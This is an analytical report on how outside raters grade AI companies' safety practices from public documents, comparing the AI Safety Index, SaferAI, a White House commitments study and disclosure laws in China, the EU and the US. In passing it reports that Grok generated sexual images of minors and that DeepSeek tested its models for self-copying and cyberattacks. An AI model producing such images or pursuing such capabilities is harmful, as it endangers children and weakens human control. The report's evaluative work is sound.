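Weak expectations about disclosure can also make what companies publish less reliable. *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure* (Marquis, Toffel and Zhou, 2016) examined 4,750 listed companies headquartered in 45 countries from 2004 to 2007 to find out which ones reported their relatively harmless environmental impacts while leaving out the serious ones.

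Their measure compares the share of its relevant impacts that a company discloses with the share of its total environmental damage that those disclosed impacts account for. If a company discloses eight of its ten relevant impacts, but those eight account for only 20% of the damage, it appears 80% transparent by the first measure and 20% by the second. The 60-point gap indicates how selective its disclosure has been.

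The more damaging companies were less likely to disclose selectively, particularly in countries where they were more exposed to scrutiny and global norms. Outside pressure therefore seems to affect which facts companies publish as well as how many. Companies in places where publication is rare may do more than they publish, which is a reason for leniency, but what they publish may also be less representative.

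A rater of AI companies could use the same method, weighting each test by the severity of the risk it covers. A developer that publishes eight tests for offensive answers but leaves out its two tests for biological weapons and cyberattacks has published 80% of its tests, but has omitted those most relevant to severe harm. The weighting would expose this gap, although raters would have to agree on the weights. In *The globalization of corporate environmental disclosure*, a summary of the research, Marquis and colleagues suggest that disclosure programmes tailor their requirements to companies' institutional environments.

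### When careful organisations look worse

Failures create a different problem, because the organisations that look hardest for them will find and report more. Amy Edmondson's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996) compared staff surveys from eight units at two hospitals with the medication errors that a separate research team detected over six months. Units whose nurse managers had better ratings from staff had higher detected error rates, although Edmondson had expected well-led teams to make fewer errors. The rates ranged from about 2 to 24 per 1,000 patient-days.

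Edmondson suspected that staff in the better-led units were more willing to talk about their mistakes. The research team reviewed patients' charts but also relied on what nurses told them, so errors could go uncounted if nurses feared punishment. To test this, she sent in an observer who did not know the error rates or the survey results. The observer's ranking of the units by openness closely matched their ranking by detected errors. Staff in the more open units treated mistakes as normal and worth discussing, while staff in others expected blame.

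Eight units make a small sample, and nobody had a complete count of the errors. In *Organizational Injury Rate Underreporting* (2008), Tahira Probst, Ty Brubaker and Anthony Barsotti studied 38 contractors at a large construction site in the northwestern United States. They compared the injury logs the contractors kept for the federal safety regulator with medical claims from the site's insurance programme. They also surveyed 1,390 employees about their companies' safety climate, meaning how seriously each company appeared to take safety.

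The contractors logged 3.11 injuries per 100 workers, but the claims revealed another 10.90 that they should have logged. The official record therefore contained only 22% of the total. Contractors with a poor safety climate left out 81% of eligible injuries, while those with a good one left out 47%.

Those percentages are enough to reverse a ranking. Suppose two contractors each have 14 injuries per 100 workers. The one with the good climate logs about 7.4 of them and the one with the poor climate about 2.7, so the first appears nearly three times as dangerous. Even if the contractor with the poor climate had twice as many injuries, it would log only about 5.3 and still look safer.

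The study covers a single construction site, and insurance claims miss injuries that workers did not have treated through the programme. The exact percentages may not apply elsewhere. But the comparison shows that under-reporting can be large and concentrated among the organisations that are most important for a safety rating to identify.

Surveys can avoid some of the incentives that distort injury logs, but people in different countries may answer them differently. *The Relationship between National Culture and Safety Culture* (Noort, Reader, Shorrock and Kirwan, 2016) compared safety-culture survey results from 13,616 air traffic management staff in 21 European countries with an index of uncertainty avoidance, which is meant to capture how uncomfortable people in a society are with ambiguity. Safety-culture scores were lower in countries with higher uncertainty avoidance.

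An international ranking of the survey scores would therefore tend to put organisations from those countries near the bottom. Noort and colleagues proposed comparing each organisation with a norm adjusted for national culture. But they also thought that culture could affect safety practice, for example by making staff more anxious about reporting incidents. If so, adjusting for the whole national difference would also hide part of a real safety problem. The survey alone can't show how much of the difference reflects actual safety, because it has no independent measure of how safe each organisation was.

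### What carries over to AI

The safety-reporting studies apply most directly when an AI developer publishes failures. A developer that monitors its models closely will find more dangerous behaviour than one that barely looks, and publishing those findings gives critics more material. DeepSeek took that risk when it let Concordia AI publish unflattering findings about its model. If raters deduct points for each bad finding without considering how hard the developer looked, they will discourage the openness they want.

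Published policies, by contrast, tend to inflate a rating. A developer gets credit for a framework whether or not its staff follow it, much as KLD's environmental strengths gave companies credit without predicting lower pollution. A document-based rating may therefore be too generous about policies and too harsh about incidents. These errors won't necessarily cancel out in the overall grade, because companies differ in how much they publish about their policies and their incidents.

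AI has no agreed outcome to check the ratings against. Clarkson could use quantities of toxic chemicals, and Probst could count injuries. In a later summary also titled *Aggregate Confusion*, Berg (2025) attributes the persistent disagreement among ESG raters to the lack of a single measurable outcome. Credit raters have one, which is whether borrowers default. Several features of the technology make this problem worse for AI safety.

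The harms that safety frameworks are meant to prevent are rare, so a clean record is weak evidence that a developer is careful. Suppose a careless developer has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe with each model it releases. After 50 releases, it would still have a 61% chance of having caused none. Regulators would consider a 1% risk per release far too high, but they could not reliably detect it by waiting for accidents.

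More frequent harms, such as fraud or dangerous medical advice, are easier to count but harder to trace to a developer's practice. Their number also depends on how many people use the model, what they use it for, and what safeguards other companies add. A developer with few users could have fewer incidents than a more careful competitor with a hundred times as many users.

Differences in model capability also complicate the comparison. A weak model may fail to help with a biological weapon because it doesn't know enough biology, even if its developer never considered the risk. A stronger model may need excellent safeguards to be equally harmless. If both had the same test results, a rater might conclude that their developers were equally careful.

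Finally, there are too few companies for the statistical methods that ESG researchers use, so a fairly accurate rating could still fail to show a statistically significant correlation with an outcome. With all twelve companies on METR's list, the correlation would have to reach about 0.58 to be significant at the 5% level. With the seven that the Future of Life Institute graded in 2025, it would have to reach about 0.75.

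However, researchers can check particular practices without an agreed measure of safety. Probst and colleagues could measure under-reporting because they had two records of the same injuries, only one of which came from the contractors. For an AI developer, the second record could be a confidential evaluation log of the kind Ding suggests. An auditor could compare the log with the developer's system cards to see how much testing the developer had left out of the cards, though this would not show whether the model was safe.

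## Ratings built from public documents

Five recent ratings of AI companies rely mainly on public documents, but they use different documents and differ in how they score missing information. These choices can change a company's grade even if its safety practices stay the same.

### How the AI Safety Index reaches a grade

The latest AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, published in July 2026, rates nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. Staff collected evidence until 3 June from system cards, policies, research papers, news reports and benchmark results. They also sent each company a 35-question survey, which Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered. Seven experts in AI research and governance then graded the evidence.

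Each expert gives a company one letter grade for a whole domain, rather than scoring each indicator, and decides how much each indicator should count. The institute converts the grades to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averages them within each domain and then across the six domains. It keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether a D means that all three experts gave a D or that one gave a B and two gave an F.

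| Overall score | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| **OpenAI** | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| **Google DeepMind** | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| **Meta** | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| **Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI)** | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| **Alibaba Cloud** | not rated | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| **xAI** | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| **DeepSeek** | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
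| **Mistral** | not rated | not rated | 0.33 |

The numerical scores are safer to rely on than the letter grades, because the 2026 report gives OpenAI a C in its table and a C+ in its text.

Where staff found no evidence on an indicator, they wrote "Not Mentioned" in the sheet that went to the experts. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral have that entry under tests for biological and chemical risk and under tests for cybersecurity risk, and all three got an F for risk assessment. The institute lets each expert decide what to infer from missing evidence, and the experts don't always agree. On governance, some found "not much to evaluate" at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers at these companies. The lack of reports is also weak evidence, since there would be none if staff were afraid to speak up.

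A gap can also appear when a company stops answering questions. In winter 2025, xAI had no public whistleblowing policy, but it told the Future of Life Institute in a survey who oversaw whistleblowing, how it kept investigations independent and how it protected staff. In 2026, xAI didn't respond to the survey, and the institute no longer counted it among the companies that had shared such details. Its governance grade fell from D to F, though its whistleblowing policy may not have changed. Its grade for information sharing, which is based partly on whether a company answers the survey, also fell from C to D. The missing answers probably don't explain xAI's whole decline, because one expert also found "gaping holes" in its risk assessment.

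### Indicators that reward publication

The definitions of the 37 indicators allow a rough count of how many reward publication itself. Ten give credit for disclosing something:

- how the company draws out a model's dangerous abilities during tests
- its strategy for preventing AI from causing an existential catastrophe
- its technical safety research
- its whistleblowing policy
- its system prompts, the standing instructions it gives its models
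- its specification of how its models should behave
- a report on its risk management to the G7
- answers to the institute's own survey
- serious incidents, including notifications to governments
- its leaders' views on extreme risks

Four more assess the published safety framework, bringing the total to 14. Another four give companies credit for a signature or a political position: signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, making the safety commitments agreed in Seoul, endorsing a statement against building superintelligence for now, and supporting safety regulation. The remaining 19 concern tests, model behaviour, safeguards, company structure and conduct.

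Other people might classify a few of these differently. For example, the indicator on military use covers transparency as well as safeguards. Two of the 18 indicators reward engagement with the institute, since it runs the survey and issued the superintelligence statement.

The institute averages across domains, so an indicator counts for more in a domain with fewer indicators. If the experts weighted indicators equally within each domain, the first 14 would determine about 42% of the overall grade, and all 18 about 49%. Graders also learn about many of the other 19 from the companies' own documents, so the index depends on disclosure for more than those 18 indicators.

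Disclosure doesn't necessarily explain 42% of the difference between two companies' scores. In winter 2025, Anthropic led DeepSeek by 1.65 points overall, and it would still have led by 1.46 without safety frameworks and information sharing, the two domains that most obviously depend on publication. Its lead was only 0.76 for current harms, where outsiders' tests supply much of the evidence. Its largest lead, 2.18, was in risk assessment, perhaps partly because the experts have very little to grade when a company publishes no system card.

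### A briefing on Chinese rules

In summer 2025, the Future of Life Institute described its method as "rather Western-centric" and warned that language barriers might affect its reading of Chinese sources. Its evidence sheets included some notes on Chinese regulation, and the winter edition added a full briefing. The briefing explains how companies respond to binding national laws, local rules, voluntary technical standards, drafts and policy guidance, and summarises the relevant rules for each domain. The institute offered the briefing as context and did not tell the experts how to adjust their grades.

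DeepSeek's score then rose by 0.65 and Z.ai's by 0.50. The other five companies in both editions gained an average of only 0.11, so whatever raised the scores mainly affected the two Chinese companies. The briefing is an obvious possible explanation, but the institute changed several other things at the same time.

It dropped two tests of how well models resist attack, one by Cisco and one involving the UK's AI Security Institute, because it could not repeat them on newer models. It also expanded its information-sharing domain, adding three indicators on voluntary commitments and moving in its indicator on lobbying. DeepSeek had stood out for its high failure rate in adversarial testing, and without the two tests its score for current harms rose from 0.85 to 1.67. Its score for information sharing rose from 0 to 1.74, its largest gain. DeepSeek did not answer the survey in either edition.

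Two experts also joined the panel, including Yi Zeng, who leads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and may have read the Chinese evidence differently from his colleagues. The companies had also changed. The experts credited Z.ai with allowing outside evaluators to publish their results without censorship, and noted that DeepSeek's employees had become more outspoken about severe risks.

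The 2026 results make the briefing look less important, because Z.ai lost almost half of its earlier gain and DeepSeek lost most of its own even though the institute kept the briefing. But other things had again changed too. The companies had new models, the institute had added indicators on safety incidents and military use, and two experts had left the panel while another had joined. To isolate the briefing's effect, the institute could give two groups of experts the same evidence and show the briefing to only one group.

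In such an experiment, the briefing might not help Chinese companies in every domain. Chinese law requires companies to label AI-generated content, and in winter 2025 the experts praised Chinese companies for complying. But on risk assessment, the briefing reports that no binding national rule explicitly covers the severe risks of advanced AI. An expert who had assumed that Chinese regulators were checking for those risks might lower a grade after reading that.

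Experts can also know about a legal duty and still give companies little credit for meeting it. In 2026 the Future of Life Institute wrote that the ratings of Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek largely reflect the Chinese regulatory environment "rather than independent safety leadership". On existential risk, it called deferring to the government "complete passivity". Giving little credit may be fair if the rules don't address the risk, but a useful test reduces risk just as much when the law requires it.

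### Reading only safety frameworks

SaferAI, an AI risk management nonprofit, rates a much narrower set of documents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scores the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies risks, decides how much risk is acceptable, reduces risks and assigns responsibility.

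Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the highest score on each criterion would score 54%, so companies could improve a lot by copying one another. Anthropic's score is out of date because it is based on a framework that the company replaced in February 2026.

Stelling and colleagues give 0% for any criterion that a company's framework doesn't mention, even if the company has described the practice elsewhere, since it may have stopped doing it. For example, Anthropic wrote a paper in 2022 about open-ended red-teaming, in which testers look for dangerous behaviour without a fixed list of risks, but the paper earns no credit if the company's current framework leaves the practice out. Seven of the 12 companies scored 0% for involving internal auditors. Some are large corporations that have auditors for other purposes, so a zero may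 mean only that the framework gives those auditors no role.

SaferAI's first rating, in 2024, considered system cards and research papers. The researchers narrowed the evidence to one document per company, partly because companies publish very different amounts, which could favour the larger ones. This makes the comparison fairer but discards evidence about what companies do.

The wording of a promise also affects its score. "We may consider" scores lower than "we will" because outsiders can't hold a company to the first. A company with cautious lawyers and reliable practice could therefore score lower than one that promises more but does less. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they may underrate companies with strong internal practice and sparse documents, and overrate companies that make detailed commitments and don't keep them. They also check whether a framework describes a process,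 not whether the process is good, so a company could earn credit for setting a danger threshold that is far too high.

Their defence is that they chose practices companies ought to document publicly. A low score then means that the framework, taken at face value, probably describes inadequate risk management. That is a reasonable standard for a document that regulators and the public are supposed to use to hold a company to account, but the score is weaker evidence of how dangerous the company's models are.

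Which documents a rater reads can affect the ranking. SaferAI put Meta (21%) slightly ahead of Google DeepMind (20%), but the AI Safety Index put Google DeepMind well ahead. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta's framework contains more explicit commitments on modelling risks and monitoring released models, while other ratings also count research and system cards. G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates whose framework SaferAI had helped write, came third with 24%.

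The two ratings aren't fully independent either. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators for its own safety-framework domain and consults SaferAI's evidence, though its own experts assign the grades. If both organisations criticise the same framework, that is partly because they assess it against the same indicators.

SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute treat companies without a framework differently. SaferAI left out Mistral and Zhipu AI (Z.ai), which had promised in Seoul to publish a framework and hadn't, as well as Alibaba and DeepSeek, which had neither promised nor published one. In 2026 the Future of Life Institute graded all four on safety frameworks. DeepSeek and Mistral got an F, while Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D-, partly because the experts gave them credit for having dedicated safety teams. So a company can get a little credit for unpublished work on an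 indicator that officially assesses a published document, if the experts hear about that work.

### Checking promises to the White House

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues examined eight commitments that 16 companies made to the US government in 2023 and 2024. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence up to the end of 2024. A company scored 1 on an indicator only if its own public documents showed that it had done what it promised. It scored 0 if the documents fell short or the researchers found none. They excluded leaks, journalism and outside analysis.

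OpenAI scored highest, with 83.3%, and Apple lowest, with 13.3%. The average was 53%. Apple signed in July 2024, so it had about five months to produce evidence, while the others had more than fifteen.

Only one of the eight commitments required companies to report anything publicly. Wang and colleagues accept that a company could have kept the other seven without publishing any proof. They think relying on public evidence is justified because the companies made their promises publicly and said they supported transparency. They also consider the method fair because each company controls its own score by deciding what to publish, and they argue that most companies could reveal more without harming their finances, reputation or security.

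These are good reasons to expect companies to publish evidence, but a score of zero still doesn't accurately measure what a company does. Companies control what they publish, so they have an equal opportunity to score well, but publishing can still be a greater burden for some than for others. The paper's title is a question about whether companies keep their promises, but the scores can only show whether companies have publicly demonstrated that they do.

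The difference is largest for security. Companies averaged only 17% for protecting their model weights, the trained parameters that a thief would need to copy a model. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but that is impossible if, as it reports, 11 companies scored zero and none scored above 66.7%.) Wang and colleagues acknowledge that publishing every detail of these defences could weaken them, but they point out that at least one company met each of the three indicators, which suggests that others could safely say more. For example, a company could confirm that it has a programme to detect insider threats without explaining how it works.

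One indicator gave a company a point for sharing non-public information with government, but the researchers needed public evidence that it had done so. Only OpenAI and Anthropic qualified, because they had signed agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. A company that briefed officials confidentially without saying so publicly would have scored 0.

Some zeros may also reflect promises that didn't suit the company. Wang and colleagues note that securing model weights is a poor fit for companies that mostly don't develop models, but such companies could still score 0 for it. By contrast, fourteen companies got full marks for watermarking, many because they make no audio or visual models and so had nothing to watermark. A "not applicable" category would have been more accurate in both cases.

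Deciding what counted as evidence was difficult even with yes-or-no questions. Two researchers scored every item independently and initially disagreed on 117 of 480, or about a quarter. They blamed the disagreements on vague commitments and uneven documentation. Publishing that figure helps readers judge how reliable the scores are, and the Future of Life Institute could publish how much its experts disagree without naming them.

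The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten companies. The members may take safety more seriously, but the forum also publishes guidance intended partly to help companies meet voluntary commitments, and its members include some of the largest technology companies. As with ESG scores, the data don't show whether higher-scoring companies have better practices or a greater capacity to document them.

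### When raters find nothing

The Foundation Model Transparency Index (latest edition Wan et al., December 2025) avoids much of this difficulty because it is designed to measure transparency. A 0 for an undisclosed item is therefore correct, unless the raters overlooked a document.

The February 2026 edition of the AI Agent Index, by contrast, uses "None found" when a search turns up nothing and "None" when the feature is absent.

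| Rating | Main evidence | What happens when raters find nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **AI Safety Index** | Public documents, news, outside tests and a company survey | The evidence sheet reads "Not Mentioned", and each expert decides what to infer |
| **SaferAI** | Published safety frameworks | The criterion scores 0%; SaferAI doesn't rate a company with no framework |
| **White House study** | Companies' own public documents | The indicator scores 0 |
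| **Foundation Model Transparency Index** | Companies' disclosures about their models | The item scores 0, as a measure of transparency |
| **AI Agent Index** | Public information about AI agents | The entry reads "None found" |

xAI and DeepSeek both got zeros for risk assessment in summer 2025. The AI Agent Index's distinction between "None" and "None found" would have helped to explain those scores. For independent testing before release, xAI's entry would have been "None", because it had admitted that it commissioned no such tests, and DeepSeek's would have been "None found", because it hadn't answered the survey.

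"None found" also depends on how well the researchers searched. Wang and colleagues reviewed hundreds of documents and used an AI search tool alongside their own search, but warned that they could still have missed some because companies remove pages or bury them deep in their websites. A search in English would miss more documents from a Chinese company. The entry would be more useful if it recorded which languages and sources the researchers checked and whether the company had a chance to correct it.

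Separate labels alone don't produce a ranking. Suppose a company demonstrably follows 12 of 30 practices, admits to not following 6, and says nothing about the other 12. Its true score lies anywhere from 40% to 80%. A rating that treats silence as failure reports 40%, the lowest possible value, without showing the uncertainty.

### Is the bias cultural?

The Future of Life Institute describes its method as Western-centric, so Chinese companies may have received low grades because Western experts wrote a test that suits Western companies. Some indicators fit this explanation. For example, a Chinese company has less reason than an American one to report to the G7, because China isn't a member. But the experts seem to have allowed for this in summer 2025, when they singled out Meta and xAI as the only companies based in G7 countries that hadn't reported.

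The 2026 scores don't divide neatly between East and West. France's Mistral scored 0.33 and America's xAI scored 0.65, both below the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. The American and British companies averaged about one point more than the Chinese ones, but the gap between Anthropic and xAI was twice as large. Companies that share a country, a language and similar disclosure norms can therefore get very different grades. SaferAI's ranking is also mixed, with the Emirati company G42 ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind, and Canada's Cohere last.

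Mistral and xAI also both got an F for current harms, where the evidence depends less on what they publish. The experts cited poor benchmark results for Mistral and, for xAI, reports that Grok had generated sexual images of minors. So publishing little can't fully explain these two companies' low ratings.

None of this rules out a bias against Chinese companies. If one exists, a Chinese company will score lower than a Western company with equally good practices, but it can still score higher than a Western company with much worse ones. Z.ai's lead over Mistral is therefore compatible with a large bias, a small one or none.

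Suppose the index penalizes every Chinese company by half a point, which is about how much more Z.ai and DeepSeek gained than the others in winter 2025. Removing the penalty would lift Z.ai to 1.38 and Alibaba Cloud to 1.37, just above Meta at 1.32, and DeepSeek to 0.97, above xAI. All three would still be well below Google DeepMind at 2.01. Z.ai would need a correction of 1.13 points to match it, which is more than Z.ai's entire 2026 score. The order of the companies in the middle and at the bottom is therefore much less certain than the lead of the top three.

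Culture is also hard to separate from a company's individual decision to stay quiet. The four companies that skipped the 2026 survey come from three regions. Answering the survey doesn't guarantee a much better grade, since Z.ai completed it and scored 0.88, while Alibaba Cloud didn't and scored 0.87.

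## Disclosure rules and unpublished practice in China, Europe and the United States

Companies publish different amounts about safety partly because they answer to different laws. China makes developers report mostly to officials, while California makes the largest developers publish. The European Union requires both, but companies send their most detailed safety reports to a regulator. A rater who reads only public documents will therefore miss more in some places than in others, even if every company obeys the law.

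### What Chinese developers must report

China's main AI rules apply to services that companies offer to the public, such as chatbots. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must assess its security and file the results with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator.

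TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, set out in 2024 what the assessment should contain. It listed 31 risks, including content that threatens the state, discrimination, privacy breaches and inaccurate answers. A provider must write at least 2,000 test questions and test its model on at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a separate set of questions that it should not answer. A national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025.

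The public sees almost none of this. The regulator publishes the names of services that have completed the process, and providers display a filing number, but nobody has to publish the scores.

Even a rater who saw the scores could not treat them simply as measures of safety. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security, and *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) explains that in China it has more often referred to public safety and social stability. The *Digital Rights Report July 2026* from the advocacy group Human Rights in China (HRIC, 2026) cites research showing that China's technical standards for generative AI increasingly include political requirements. A model can therefore lose marks for discussing a banned political topic, which has nothing to do with whether it would help someone build a weapon. China Media Project's *How China Sees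 AI Safety* (2025) goes further and calls key parts of the state's approach "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies".

Labelling is easier for outsiders to check. Since September 2025, services have had to attach visible labels and hidden identifying data to AI-generated content, and any user can see whether the visible labels are there.

Rules in force since November 2025 give most network operators four hours to notify officials of a relatively serious cybersecurity incident, and the 2023 measures require AI providers to tell officials about illegal content they discover. Neither rule requires companies to publish these reports, so regulators could know about many incidents at a developer that raters have never heard of.

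Alibaba and then ByteDance announced in the summer of 2026 that they were taking AI agent features offline because of new regulations on human-like AI services, according to Trivium China's *ByteDance joins Ali in pulling AI agents offline* (2026). A rating based on safety frameworks and system cards would probably miss such withdrawals.

### China's voluntary frameworks

China relies mainly on guidance for the severe risks that Western safety frameworks cover. In September 2026, TC260 published the third edition of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which explicitly adds the risk of losing control of AI (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). The same month, Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* noted that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and the combination of AI with biology as risks.

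Companies don't have to follow the framework, but guidance in China can lead to standards that regulators later use. TC260 has also proposed eight standards for AI agents, six of them priorities for the next one to two years, including one on security testing. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes the proposals as mostly about near-term problems such as data leaks and unauthorised tool use, though they also include limits on an agent's autonomy. Officials recently announced plans for legislation covering AI's whole life cycle, which could make some of this binding.

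In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed safety commitments organised by the AI Industry Alliance of China. They promised to set up safety teams, red-team their models before release and be more open about what their models can do. The policy researcher Scott Singer saw "a surprising consensus" with the promises of American developers. China Media Project quotes him, then warns that the Communist Party's goals for AI limit what individual companies and scientists can do.

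The promise to red-team is weak evidence that the signatories do it. They also promised openness, and DeepSeek published very little about safety for months after signing. Since DeepSeek was slow to keep the promise outsiders could check, it may have been slow to keep the others too.

### The EU's mixture of public and private reports

Since 2 August 2025, the EU AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. It does not require them to publish most other information. They must keep technical documentation that the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, can request, and give business customers the information they need to build on the model.

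The Act imposes further duties on developers of models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers must evaluate these models, including by attacking their safeguards. They must also reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents to the AI Office. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

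The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. A company that signs its safety chapter writes a safety framework and sends the AI Office a report on each covered model by the time of release. It has to report serious incidents within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm. It publishes only a summary of the framework and the reports, and only where that helps others assess or reduce systemic risk, and it can leave out commercially sensitive details.

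OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. If any of Mistral's models counts as posing systemic risk, the AI Office should have a safety report on it that the Future of Life Institute's experts could not read when they ranked the company last. Unpublished practice may therefore explain a low score in Europe as well as in China, but nobody outside the AI Office can tell how much of Mistral's score it explains.

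### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a safety framework. With each new model, they must also publish a report summarising their assessment of catastrophic risk and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

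California receives some information that the public doesn't. Large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days, or warn an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Companies can redact their public documents to protect trade secrets or security, but they must explain what kind of information they removed and keep the original for five years.

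SB 53 lets developers choose their own tests, so a company can comply by publishing a thin framework and following it. The EU requires the most capable models to be evaluated regardless of the developer's framework. But SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, so exaggeration can cost a company more than it would if only a rater were judging its statements.

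New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles California's law but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator.

| | Developers must publish | Developers must tell officials | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| **China** | Labels on AI-generated content and a filing number | Security assessments, cybersecurity incidents and illegal content | In force; guidance on severe risks is voluntary |
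| **European Union** | A summary of training content; signatories of the code also publish some safety summaries | Technical documents on request and serious incidents; signatories also send full safety reports | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| **California** | A safety framework and a report with each new model | Serious incidents and risks from internal use | In force since January 2026 |
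| **New York** | A safety framework | Safety incidents, within 72 hours | Due in January 2027 |

A missing document therefore means different things in different places. A rater can fairly mark down a large developer covered by SB 53 for publishing no safety framework, because the law requires it to publish one. If a Chinese developer publishes no results from its content tests, a rater learns almost nothing, because the law required it to run the tests and give the results to the regulator. A missing evaluation of biological or cyber risks is harder to interpret in China, where no binding rule requires a developer to run or publish one.

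Some Chinese companies may also fall under the foreign laws. The EU's rules cover any developer that puts a model on the European market, wherever the developer is based. Alibaba and Tencent far exceed California's revenue threshold, but it is unclear whether either has trained a model with enough computing power to be covered.

### Safety results for 857 Chinese releases

SemiAnalysis's *Beijing Will Not Pace the Frontier* (2026) is the largest count of what Chinese developers publish about safety testing. It covers 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by nine companies: Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun.

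A release counted if the researchers could match a published safety-evaluation result to that specific model. According to China Economic Review, 31 releases (3.6%) met this criterion, and only nine (1.1%) had results at or before launch. The researchers found no safety disclosure for 813 releases, so another 13 apparently had some disclosure but no result for the specific model.

That rule excludes general accounts of how a company tests its models, however good they are. It also gives a result on offensive answers the same weight as one on biological weapons, so the share of releases with published results on severe risks is probably lower than 3.6%.

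The figure also depends on which releases are counted. The count begins in 2021, before publishing safety results was common anywhere, and weights minor models and flagships equally, so the figure for recent flagships could be much higher. A comparison with American companies would need to count their releases the same way, including minor models as well as those with long system cards.

For 22 of the 31 releases, the results appeared only after launch. DeepSeek, for example, released R1 in January 2025, but the reviewed paper with its safety report came out in September. Some of those companies may have tested late, and others may have tested in time but published late. Late testing matters most for open-weight models, because a developer that finds a serious problem can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

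The nine companies have not published the results of most of the content tests that Chinese law required them to run. All nine offer chatbots to the Chinese public, so each must have run the tests, but only 31 of their 857 releases have published results. Some releases did not go through the tests because they came out before August 2023 or never became public services in China. But even if only half of the releases were tested, the 31 with published results would be about 7% of those tested.

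The same reasoning doesn't work for dangerous-capability evaluations. No Chinese law establishes that companies run them, so a rater has to look for other evidence.

### DeepSeek's unpublished evaluations

The most specific evidence of unpublished work on severe risks comes from Chow's 2025 newspaper report, *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for 'frontier risks'*. Chow cited a person familiar with the matter, who said that DeepSeek had tested its models' ability to copy themselves and carry out cyberattacks. DeepSeek did not publish the results or respond to the newspaper's request for comment.

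Chow could not establish which models DeepSeek had tested or when. It is also unknown how demanding the tests were. An evaluation of cyber risk could be a researcher spending an afternoon asking a chatbot to write malware, or a team spending a month trying to get an agent to break into a network. The source may also have wanted DeepSeek to look responsible at a time when Beijing was encouraging companies to take such risks seriously.

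Still, the claim is plausible. It is specific to two abilities, which makes it more informative than a general assurance about safety, and DeepSeek later paid for an outside assessment of similar risks and allowed its publication. If the source was right, DeepSeek deserved more than the zero it received for risk assessment in 2025, although a rater could not have determined how much more. The report provides no evidence that DeepSeek had tested for biological risks by then, and it does not cover the other eight companies in SemiAnalysis's count.

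### CAICT's tests and their missing names

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, has tested Chinese models since 2024 and works with the AI Industry Alliance to get companies to take part. Its first safety benchmark, released in April 2024, covered power-seeking and hostility to humanity as well as more ordinary problems, according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*.

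In July 2025, CAICT released an assessment of 15 models: nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu AI and two from DeepSeek. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* gives the results and describes the tests as assessments of coding models.

| CAICT's risk category | Number of models |
|---|---|
| **Controllable** | 1 |
| **Low** | 3 |
| **Medium** | 9 |
| **High** | 2 |

CAICT left most of the results it reported anonymous. Only four models in the whole test were in the two safest categories, so at least five of Alibaba's nine must have been medium or high risk. DeepSeek and Zhipu AI had fewer models in the test, and the totals are consistent with all of their results being good, all being bad, or any mix. A rater therefore couldn't use the assessment to compare the three companies.

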